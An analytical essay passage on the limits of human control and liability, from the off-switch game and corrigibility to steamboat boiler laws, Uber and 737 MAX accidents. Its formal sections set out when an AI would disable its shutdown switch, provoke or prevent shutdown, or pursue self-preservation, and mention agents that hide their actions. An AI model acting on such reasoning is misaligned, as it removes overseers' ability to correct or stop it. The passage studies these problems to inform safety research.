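| How quickly do organisations give AI systems dangerous tasks? | Over decades, after trials on safer tasks | Within months, or inside AI companies before release |
| Do companies use the controls they already have? | Usually, because failures are expensive | Only after a serious incident |
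| Do dangerous tendencies appear while the stakes are low? | Yes, in tests and early use | No, the system behaves well until it can do serious damage |
| How far can AI surpass people who have AI to help them? | Not far in most tasks | Far enough to get around human checks |

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested. The second matters a great deal for correctability, because a supervisor is not much of a safeguard if the system can talk them out of shutting it down.

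The incidents of 2026 bear on the third question. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. This is some evidence that warnings come early, but it is limited because incidents that a system hid well would be missing from the record.

There is less evidence about how fast people could respond. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises in April and June 2025 that simulated a loss of control at a leading AI company. According to the report, monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. The organisers used a time-sensitive scenario, so the exercises are better evidence of what happens when time is short than of how often it will be.

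Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Yampolskiy wants proof before people build the most capable systems, while Narayanan and Kapoor are willing to correct mistakes as they appear. Choosing between these positions requires judging how much risk of an irreversible disaster is acceptable.

### The off-switch game

So far, stopping a machine has depended on people reaching the off switch in time. A capable AI system could also disable the switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a game between a robot and a person to model when a machine would have a reason to leave its switch alone.

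The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, but it does not know U exactly. It can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to get as much value as possible for the person, and it "prefers" an option only in the sense that it calculates a higher expected value for that option.

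Its incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

E is the expected value, and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The first term is the value the robot expects from waiting, and the second is the value it expects from the better of acting and switching off. If Δ is positive, the robot waits.

Suppose the action has a 95% chance of being worth +10 and a 5% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 on average. A perfect judge would allow the action when it is good and block it when bad, so waiting for the judge's decision is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 on average. The robot therefore gains an average of 1 by leaving the switch alone, even though it was already fairly sure the action was good.

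Now suppose the judge makes the wrong decision at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

9.5 × (1 − e) − 1 × e = 9.5 − 10.5e.

This exceeds 8.5 only if e is below about 9.5%. With a worse judge, the robot expects to serve the person better by ignoring her. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Chance that the action is harmful | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which waiting no longer pays |
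|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot's overconfidence is therefore dangerous. For example, if a judge errs 5% of the time and the robot puts the chance of harm at 1% when it is really 5%, the robot bypasses the judge and one action in 20 does harm. With a correct estimate, it would have waited for the judge, and only one action in 400 would have done harm.

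In this example, the robot has more reason to bypass a judge who blocks good actions than one who misses bad ones. Blocking good actions accounts for 9.5 of the 10.5 units lost to the judge's errors in the formula. A judge who never blocks a good action but misses every bad one makes waiting worth 8.5, the same as acting, so the robot has no reason to disable the switch, even though it protects nobody.

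Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot is uncertain whether the action would turn out good or bad. Waiting is better because the robot learns something about U from the person's decision. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from it, and waiting would never be the best choice.

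For people who make mistakes, they assume that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and derive

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

In this formula, π′ measures how sharply the person's approval rises with the value of the action, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty and a more discerning person both strengthen the robot's reason to wait. The paper's example of the opposite case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has a clear task that the toddler doesn't understand.

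The game shows that a machine can have a reason to accept correction without a separate rule requiring it to obey. But this result assumes that the robot aims at what is good for the person, which is much of what AI developers are trying to achieve in the first place. It also assumes that the robot's uncertainty is realistic, that it judges the person's reliability correctly, and that it loses nothing by waiting. In the example, a robot that lost more than 1 unit by waiting would act at once, even with a perfect judge available.

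Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that the game consists of a single decision and the person is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn about U elsewhere, it might disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself. Even a robot that left the switch alone while it learned would tolerate fewer human errors as its confidence grew (see the table).

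Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is too unsure of what people want keeps asking and gets little done. The loss is greater when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, since a robot that is too sure of what people want, and knows them to be irrational, has less reason to defer.

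### The shutdown problem

The robot in the off-switch game is uncertain about its goal, whereas many formal models of AI assume an agent with a fixed goal. Such an agent has a simpler reason to protect itself, since it cannot achieve its goal if it is off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace this argument to Steve Omohundro, who in 2008 described self-preservation as a likely subgoal of almost any objective. Others have replied that a machine will not resist shutdown unless someone programs it to preserve itself, but Omohundro's argument requires only that the agent have a goal that shutdown would prevent it from reaching.

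AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down and does not work against them. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Nate Soares and colleagues looked in *Corrigibility* (2015) for a way to add to an agent's goals so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before.

Designers could reward an agent for shutting down, but the right reward is hard to set. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 0, and there is a 20% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. Leaving the button alone is worth 8 on average and disabling it is worth 10, so the agent will disable it if doing so reduces its reward by less than 2. If the designers make shutdown worth 12, leaving the button alone is worth 10.4 on average and getting someone to press it is worth 12. The agent now gains by provoking a shutdown, for example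 by behaving alarmingly, if doing so reduces its reward by less than 1.6.

Only a reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives. Soares and his colleagues found a general method of adjusting an agent's goals to make it indifferent in this way. An indifferent agent does not try to control its switch, but it has no reason to maintain it either. If keeping the switch connected used even a little power that the agent could put towards its task, the agent would do better to disconnect it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the advantage of uncertainty is that it can give the agent a positive reason to keep the switch working.

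In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the difficulty of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents whose preferences meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the press, even when they must give something up to do so.

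Thornley proposes dropping the assumption that an agent must rank every pair of outcomes. The agent would have preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but not between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths. Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent. If you are exactly indifferent between two jobs, an extra dollar a year should decide the matter, but it may change nothing if you have no preference because the jobs are too different to compare. Similarly, a small advantage would not lead Thornley's agent to disable its shutdown button.

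Such an agent could still break the button by accident while doing something else, and without a preference it would have no reason to repair the button. Both remedies are also hard to put into practice. Developers train today's AI systems on examples and rewards rather than writing down their preferences one by one, so they cannot simply insert a compensating reward or a gap in the rankings. They would have to train a system to behave as if it had one, then find out whether it still did so in situations they had not tested.

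## Legal responsibility as a limit on harm

Developers who want an AI system to accept correction have to give it a reason to do so. Lawmakers similarly have to give the people who build and run machines a reason to prevent harm, and they usually do this by making someone, such as the owner, pay for the damage. A law can also give a named person the duty to stop a dangerous machine and the authority to do so even if colleagues object. The Waterfall guard did not have that authority in practice. After an accident, damages pay for repairs, and a lawsuit gives both sides a reason to find out what went wrong.

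The strength of the incentive depends on what the owner can expect to pay. An owner who thinks only of money will buy a precaution if

c < Δp × s × min(L, W).

Here c is the yearly cost of the precaution, Δp is how much it lowers the yearly chance of an accident, s is the chance that the victims win compensation, L is the harm, and W is the owner's total wealth. Suppose a boiler explosion would do $100,000 of harm, and a safer boiler would cost an extra $600 a year and cut the yearly chance of an explosion from 2% to 1%. The safer boiler prevents $1,000 of harm a year on average, so an owner who is certain to pay in full will buy it. An owner with only $20,000 to lose would save $200 a year on average, and so keeps the old boiler. A rich owner also keeps the old boiler if victims win only one case in ten. Economists call owners' inability to pay in full the judgment-proof problem, after a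 1986 article by Steven Shavell.

### The steamboat law of 1838

Steamboats on the Mississippi, the Ohio and other western rivers of the United States had high-pressure boilers, which sometimes burst. The *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing between 120 and 151 people. That July the U.S. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, the first federal safety regulation.

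Under the act, a burst boiler counted as evidence of negligence in a civil suit unless the owner could show otherwise. Crew members whose misconduct or inattention killed someone were guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years' hard labour. A federal judge, McCaleb, told a grand jury that a defendant's motive or intent made no difference.

The act also required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months, but the inspections were weak. The owner paid the inspector $5 for each one, and the law set no standard for a sound boiler. When the Senate Committee on Commerce reviewed the act in March 1840, it found that some inspectors had issued certificates without boarding the boat, taking the master's word that all was well, and that the law set no penalty for this. Inspectors rarely if ever tested a boiler under pressure, although the committee considered this the only practical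 way to find hidden weaknesses.

The threat of a lawsuit did not make up for this. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, report that few victims sued, partly because of attitudes to lawsuits at the time and the typical owner having too little money to be worth suing, so both s and W in the formula above were small. The Senate committee added that insurance reduced the owners' risk without reducing the public's, and that engineers grew so used to danger that fear for their own lives did not make them careful.

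Even a careful engineer might not have known how to prevent an explosion. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat did, and the fire could then overheat metal that the water no longer covered. The 1838 act required the crew to open the safety valve at every stop. The Senate committee warned that opening the valve without continuing to pump water would empty the boiler faster and help cause the explosion it was meant to prevent. Yet a captain could be charged with manslaughter if he failed to order the valve opened and people died as a result.

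The committee's own theory was that water washing back over red-hot metal produced a sudden burst of steam. Between 1831 and 1836, researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had used federal money to blow up test boilers, and found instead that adding water to a boiler full of very hot, dry steam lowered the pressure. Only 500 separate copies of their report existed, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

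### Inspection under the law of 1852

In August 1852 the U.S. Congress replaced most of this system for passenger steamers. Inspectors had to test every boiler once a year with water pressure, using one and a half times the working pressure for high-pressure boilers. They could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach, and they had to check that the pumps could supply the boilers whether or not the boat was moving. Owners' fees now went to the Treasury, which paid the inspectors a fixed salary. An inspector who knowingly signed a false certificate risked a fine or prison. Engineers and pilots needed a licence, which they could lose for negligence.

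One section required a river steamer to anchor or moor as soon as it prudently could if the engineer on watch thought damaged machinery made it unsafe to go on, or if the pilot thought the same because of fog or darkness. The master could overrule them, but he and the owners then had to pay for any injury to passengers that followed from the danger, even if they had taken every care.

Historians have disagreed about how much the laws achieved. John Burke's 1966 article *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* described a failure of self-interest followed by increasingly enlightened regulation. Langlois and colleagues tested this account against new estimates of explosions and traffic on the western rivers. The totals below are their yearly rates multiplied by the miles that passengers and crew travelled.

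| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | 63 | 735 | 24.6 | 11.7 |
| 1839–46 | 67 | 502 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| 1847–52 | 84 | 1,055 | 10.7 | 12.6 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 2.8 | 12.3 |

The death rate fell by about 70% after the first law, but 282 of the 735 deaths in the earlier period came in 1838 alone, and travel had been getting safer for years. Langlois and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for this trend, the age of the fleet and the crowding on board. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 law, but they did find one from the 1852 law, after which boats had about 65% fewer explosions per mile than the model would otherwise predict (the law's coefficient for the logarithm of the explosion rate was −1.049, and e^−1.049 ≈ 0.35).

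The law's effect is hard to separate in the model from other changes around 1850. An independently driven pump, known as the doctor, had begun to feed boilers while boats were docked. Glass water gauges had become practical, and wrought iron was replacing brittle cast iron at the ends of boilers. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts from the Franklin Institute's findings in 10,000 copies. Langlois and colleagues checked the timing by testing other years as the date the law took effect. The effect disappeared for 1848 and 1850, which supports the law's role, but a weaker effect remained for 1854 and 1856.

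They also projected the explosion rate without the law. The actual rate was 77% below the projection in 1853 but only 42% below it in 1860, because the projected rate was falling too. On these figures, the law partly brought forward an improvement that was already under way.

Contemporaries noticed the drop immediately. According to the inspectors' first annual report, cited in Mashaw (2008), explosions had fallen to a fifth of their earlier yearly rate and deaths had fallen by 75%. The inspectors declined to say whether the law or luck was responsible. An enthusiast quoted in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* claimed that not one passenger had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries in the law's first seven months, but Scientific American complained in *Steamboat Accidents* that a great number of accidents had still taken place.

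Liability in court probably did little to reduce boiler explosions. According to Langlois and colleagues, the owners got Congress to drop the presumption of negligence in 1852. The act leaves some doubt about this, since it never mentions the presumption and repeals only earlier rules that conflict with the act itself. If they are right, explosions fell after lawsuits had become less of a threat to owners and inspection had become strict. An inspector can refuse to certify a bad boiler whether or not its owner could pay for the damage from an explosion.

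The law made explosions rarer but not less deadly. Each killed about 12 people on average both before and after 1852. The law lowered the average harm over time but did not limit the harm a single failure could cause.

Officials also wanted a device that did not depend on the engineer. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the Evans Patent Safety Guard, which used an alloy that melted when a boiler grew too hot. By 1855 the Treasury had put it on hundreds of boats in case engineers were negligent. The engineers called it an intolerable nuisance that robbed them of control over their own machinery, and by the early 1860s they had got rid of it. Their objection was reasonable, because the guard apparently did not work well and an engineer could still lose his licence over an accident.

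### Brakes after the Armagh disaster

British railway law relied more on a device. On 12 June 1889, an excursion train carrying about 940 people stalled on a slope near Armagh in Ireland. The crew divided it, intending to take the front part ahead, but the carriages left behind rolled back into the next train. Eighty people died, and about a third of those injured were children. Parliament passed a new Regulation of Railways Act within twelve weeks.

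The excursion train had a continuous brake, which works on every carriage at once, but this type needed a vacuum to hold it on. When the crew uncoupled the rear carriages, the vacuum was lost and only hand brakes held them. The 1889 act allowed the Board of Trade, the government department in charge of railways, to order companies to fit continuous brakes that apply themselves whenever the connection fails. Such a brake would have held the rear carriages in place after they were uncoupled.

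An automatic brake works like a dead man's switch, except that it is triggered by a broken connection instead of an operator letting go. The law made the companies responsible for fitting the brake, which could then stop runaway carriages without anyone having to notice them or decide to act. This worked because engineers understood the hazard and a stationary train is safe. Officials could also check whether a company had fitted the right brake, which is much easier than judging whether its staff were careful.

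### The responsibility gap

The boiler laws assumed that someone could have prevented an explosion by running the boat properly. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this assumption fails for machines that learn. We normally hold people responsible for a machine's behavior only if they can foresee and control it. A machine that changes its own rules as it runs may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be blamed.

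The law can make someone pay without settling who deserves blame. Under strict liability, a person who keeps a tiger pays for the injuries it causes, even if the cage was good. Employers pay for their employees' negligence at work even when no manager could have foreseen it. The steamboat law of 1852 took a similar approach to masters and owners who carried on after a warning. Matthias was mainly concerned with whether blame would be just, so these laws do not refute him. To limit harm, however, the incentive matters more than the blame. A company that has to pay for accidents it cannot foresee still has a reason to use the machine less, or only where mistakes do little damage.

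Designers are also partly to blame for some of the gap. A company chooses whether its system keeps learning after release and whether the system records its actions, so the law can require traceability. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Logs help investigators find out which company's system took an action and what information the system had, but they are less useful for explaining why it took that action or predicting what it will do next.

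*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 article by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for judging whether anyone is really in charge of such a system. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The *tracing* condition requires that its actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or operation who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for what it does.

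Neither condition requires a person to operate the controls. An automatic brake that applies itself when a train's cars separate can satisfy both, because it does what the railway's engineers want for the reason they want it. A person who approves a thousand decisions an hour without understanding them does not satisfy either condition just by being present. The account's weakness is that both conditions come in degrees. It does not say how much understanding is enough, and a court would need a more definite rule.

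### The driver in the Uber test car

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for an operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

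The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is a good test of the idea. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night when an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck her. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over if anything went wrong.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software detected an imminent crash 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back hard braking for one second, because Uber's engineers wanted to avoid needless emergency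 stops. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo, the car's maker, had built in.

Vasquez was looking down for much of the trip, and the NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to guard against the inattention that automation encourages. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the footage from the cameras inside them.

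The case therefore only partly fits Elish's description. Vasquez had a working brake and, according to the NTSB, probably enough time to use it, even allowing for the seconds people need to take over from automation. But the company had designed a job that required watching a car that usually drove itself, and Bainbridge had explained decades earlier why people do that badly. The tracking condition was also not met, because the software did not respond properly to a pedestrian in the road.

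Only the operator, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, so the company paid something but did not have to defend its decisions at a public trial.

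A Miami jury divided the responsibility differently in August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires supervision, reached for a dropped phone and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon. The jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. If verdicts like this stand, a company can no longer count on an inattentive driver being held solely liable when its poor design contributed to a crash.

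### Liability for AI agents

An AI agent takes a series of actions through software tools, often without anyone approving each one, so there may be no operator to blame. A company could argue that the agent acted on its own. Air Canada made a similar argument after its website's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

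California has written the same principle into law. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else shares the fault. Matthias's gap can therefore still arise in a negligence case, because a company that could not have foreseen what its agent did may not have been negligent.

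European law relies less on foresight. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024), which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. A maker that still controls its software after the sale also cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect came from a later update or the lack of a needed security update.

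The directive covers death, injury, and damage to individuals' property and data, but not purely financial loss or losses to companies. If an agent emptied a firm's bank account, the firm would have to rely on its contracts or on national rules, most of which require proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

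Agents also bring back the problem of the steamboat owner with nothing to lose. A start-up with $2 million can run an agent that acts for thousands of customers at once. If the agent does $500 million of damage before anyone stops it, the victims can recover at most 0.4% of their losses from the start-up, even if a court holds it fully liable. For the rest, they would have to turn to insurance or prove a separate claim against a richer defendant, such as the company that developed the underlying model.

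## What accident investigations show about human intervention

Accident investigators reconstruct what people saw, did and had time for, sometimes to the second, and usually leave it to the courts to decide who has to pay. Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) warns readers of its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), on the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, that it does not mean to imply blame or liability. Such reports show which step in an intervention failed and how much time people had. In several of the best-known cases, people intervened and made things worse.

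### Misleading instruments at Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. Nuclear fuel goes on producing heat after shutdown, so the reactor still needed cooling water. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and water escaped through it. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, which made it look as if the valve had closed.

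Emergency pumps came on automatically about two minutes later. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. If they had left the pumps alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, puts the water loss in the first 100 minutes at about 32,000 gallons, an average of 320 a minute. The pumps' full flow was about three times that rate, but the reduced flow replaced less than a third of the water being lost.

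The operators cut the flow because they thought the system held too much water. They feared that the plant was "going solid", or filling with water until no steam remained to cushion changes in pressure. They judged this from the level in the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the pressure high enough to stop the rest of the water from boiling. *An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1979) explains that operators learned to watch this level carefully because a high level normally meant enough water. But the open valve was at the top of the pressurizer. As the pressure fell, water around the core began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose while the reactor emptied. No gauge showed the water level in the reactor itself.

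By Three Mile Island Alert's count, the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing a backup valve. Later reconstructions suggest that the water level fell below the top of the core a little under two hours into the accident, so the suggestion came roughly half an hour too late. About half the core melted, although the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material.

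The crew noticed trouble at once and had the authority to act, but misunderstood what was happening. Perrow blamed the system for the misunderstanding. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an opinion piece on a nuclear blog, defends the operators' decision to cut the flow on the grounds that they were trained to do so.

An earlier incident supports that view. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. According to BTW Media, the pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators interrupted the emergency cooling before they closed the backup valve. The core survived, partly because the reactor was running at only about 9% of full power. Since the Three Mile Island crew later made the same mistake with the same kind of gauge, poor individual judgement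 is an unlikely explanation. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident that operators needed more precise instructions, but nobody acted on it.

### The shutdown command at Chernobyl

The automatic shutdown worked at Three Mile Island, but at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine, the shutdown command may have set off the explosion. On 26 April 1986 the crew was running a test at low power to find out whether a slowing turbine could briefly drive the cooling pumps. According to the timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button at 01:23:40 on the foreman's instructions, and alarms for a rapid rise in power came on three seconds later. The operating log entry for 01:24 records severe shocks and the control rods stopping before they were fully in.

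Control rods slow a reactor by absorbing neutrons. In this design, the RBMK, a length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with a column of water underneath. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so a descending rod replaced water with graphite at the bottom of the core and sped up the reaction there until the absorbing part arrived. The crew had withdrawn nearly all the rods, so many of them had this effect at once. A rod took about 18 seconds to insert fully.

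The operators did not know about this effect, according to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*. They seem to have believed that the reactor was safe as long as the equivalent of 15 rods remained in the core, however the rods were arranged. That night they had gone below even that limit. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the test, wrote in *Nuclear Engineering International* that the reactor's documents did not mention that its emergency protection could drive it out of control. He went to prison for his part in the accident and had an interest in blaming the designers, but the association's account supports him on this point.

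An international advisory group's 1986 report on Chernobyl stressed the operators' errors. After new information came out, the group revised its findings in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993). It gave much more weight to the design of the control rods but stood by its general conclusions about the causes.

Engineers still disagree about what started the runaway. In one account, described by Nuclear Engineering International, the slowing pumps let water boil into steam at the bottom of the core, which raises the power in this reactor. By this account, the crew pressed the button too late, and the rods moved too slowly to prevent the disaster. In the other account, pressing the button started the runaway, so the intervention caused the disaster. In both, the crew had only seconds left and no other way to stop the reactor. Tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had revealed the problem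 with the rods in 1983, so people could have fixed it in the three years before the accident.

### Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov's famous intervention was to refuse to pass on an alarm. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow and had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. By his own account, he decided within about five minutes. A real missile would have taken about half an hour to arrive.

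Petrov had several reasons for judging the alarm false, none of them conclusive. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and the system had reported five. He had worked on the satellite system, which was new, and did not fully trust it. Staff who checked the satellite's pictures could not see a launch. Ground radar showed nothing, but this was weak evidence because missiles would not yet have risen above the radar's horizon. Petrov later said the odds that the alarm was real were about even. Investigators eventually traced it to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

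Much of this account comes from Petrov's own interviews and the memoirs of his former commander, Yuri Votintsev, who made the incident public in the 1990s. No published investigation of it is as detailed as the reports on the other cases here. People also dispute how close the incident came to war. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single person or system could have triggered a nuclear response, because the rules required confirmation from several sources. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied Soviet command procedures, thought that leaders with only minutes to decide might well have retaliated after a confirmed warning. Relations between the two countries were very bad that month because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September.

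Further checks would probably have reduced the danger, but nobody can say by how much. Petrov believed the outcome depended on who was on duty. He had trained as an engineer, and he thought colleagues with a purely military background might have passed the alarm on.

### The 737 MAX and the three-second assumption

In October 2018, two crews flew the same Boeing 737 MAX on consecutive days with the same fault, and only one landed safely. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to make its nose rise too easily in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It tilted the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down whenever a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the oncoming air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single false reading could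 activate it in normal flight.

Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within three seconds and correct the stabiliser. It therefore classed such an activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, for which KNKT gives an acceptable probability of one in 100,000. The limit for a "hazardous" failure is one in 10 million, and designers generally need two sensors to meet it. The assumption about pilots' responses helped to justify using only one sensor.

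The sensor's failure rate is uncertain. KNKT estimated one failure per million flight hours, but based this on a single event. Boeing's longer record for the 737 includes 25 stall warnings during or soon after take-off in 240 million flight hours, or roughly one per 10 million hours, and most were due to sensor failures. Either rate was low enough for a failure classified as "major", but pilots were a much weaker safeguard than that classification required.

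MCAS moved the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees a second, or 0.81 degrees during the assumed three-second delay. During development, Boeing had raised the limit for one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, a movement that takes about nine seconds. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the end of its travel. Boeing tested an unwanted activation in a flight simulator, but according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the tests did not include the false sensor reading that could cause it, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms that such a reading sets off.

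#### The crew that recovered

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Bali, replaced a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. As the aircraft took off for Jakarta that evening, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and it kept shaking throughout the flight of about 96 minutes. He gave control to the first officer, compared both pilots' displays with the standby instrument, and concluded his own display was wrong. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat then noticed the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back.

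After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain recognised the symptoms of a runaway stabiliser and used two cutout switches to disconnect its electric motor. KNKT found that the crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise and understand the problem. They had pulled back on the column within two or three seconds, so the three-second assumption was nearly right about their first reaction. On earlier 737s, pulling the column interrupted an automatic nose-down movement, but Boeing had disabled this feature whenever MCAS was operating. Pulling back therefore kept the nose up for a while but didn't stop the automatic movements.

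#### The crews that did not

The next morning another crew flew the aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS first activated about two and a half minutes after the start of the take-off run, when the flaps had fully retracted. The captain had the flaps extended again, which happened to stop MCAS because it worked only with the flaps up. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals, so the pilots had no way of knowing why the problem had gone away. About two minutes later they retracted the flaps, and MCAS activated again.

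The captain then countered more than 20 activations in about six minutes. When these began, the first officer had only just found the checklist for unreliable airspeed and started reading it. The captain had first asked him to carry out its opening steps from memory nearly four minutes earlier. The checklist did not address the runaway stabiliser. Because nobody had declared an emergency, air traffic controllers gave the crew eight heading changes. The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The first officer corrected the stabiliser too briefly each time, and the force needed to hold the column rose to 103 pounds, against a regulatory limit of 75. The flight recorder stopped 60 seconds after he said he had control. All 189 people on board died.

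Partial corrections were especially dangerous because MCAS reset each time the pilots used their electric switches, and could act again five seconds later. If each activation moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot reversed only 1.5, the stabiliser would be 1 degree from its starting position after the first correction and 2 degrees after the second, and would reach its limit of 4.2 degrees during the third activation. Pilots could have prevented this build-up by correcting fully or using the cutout switches. Leaving the electric switches alone after the first activation would also have prevented it, but a pilot who did not know about MCAS was unlikely to think of that.

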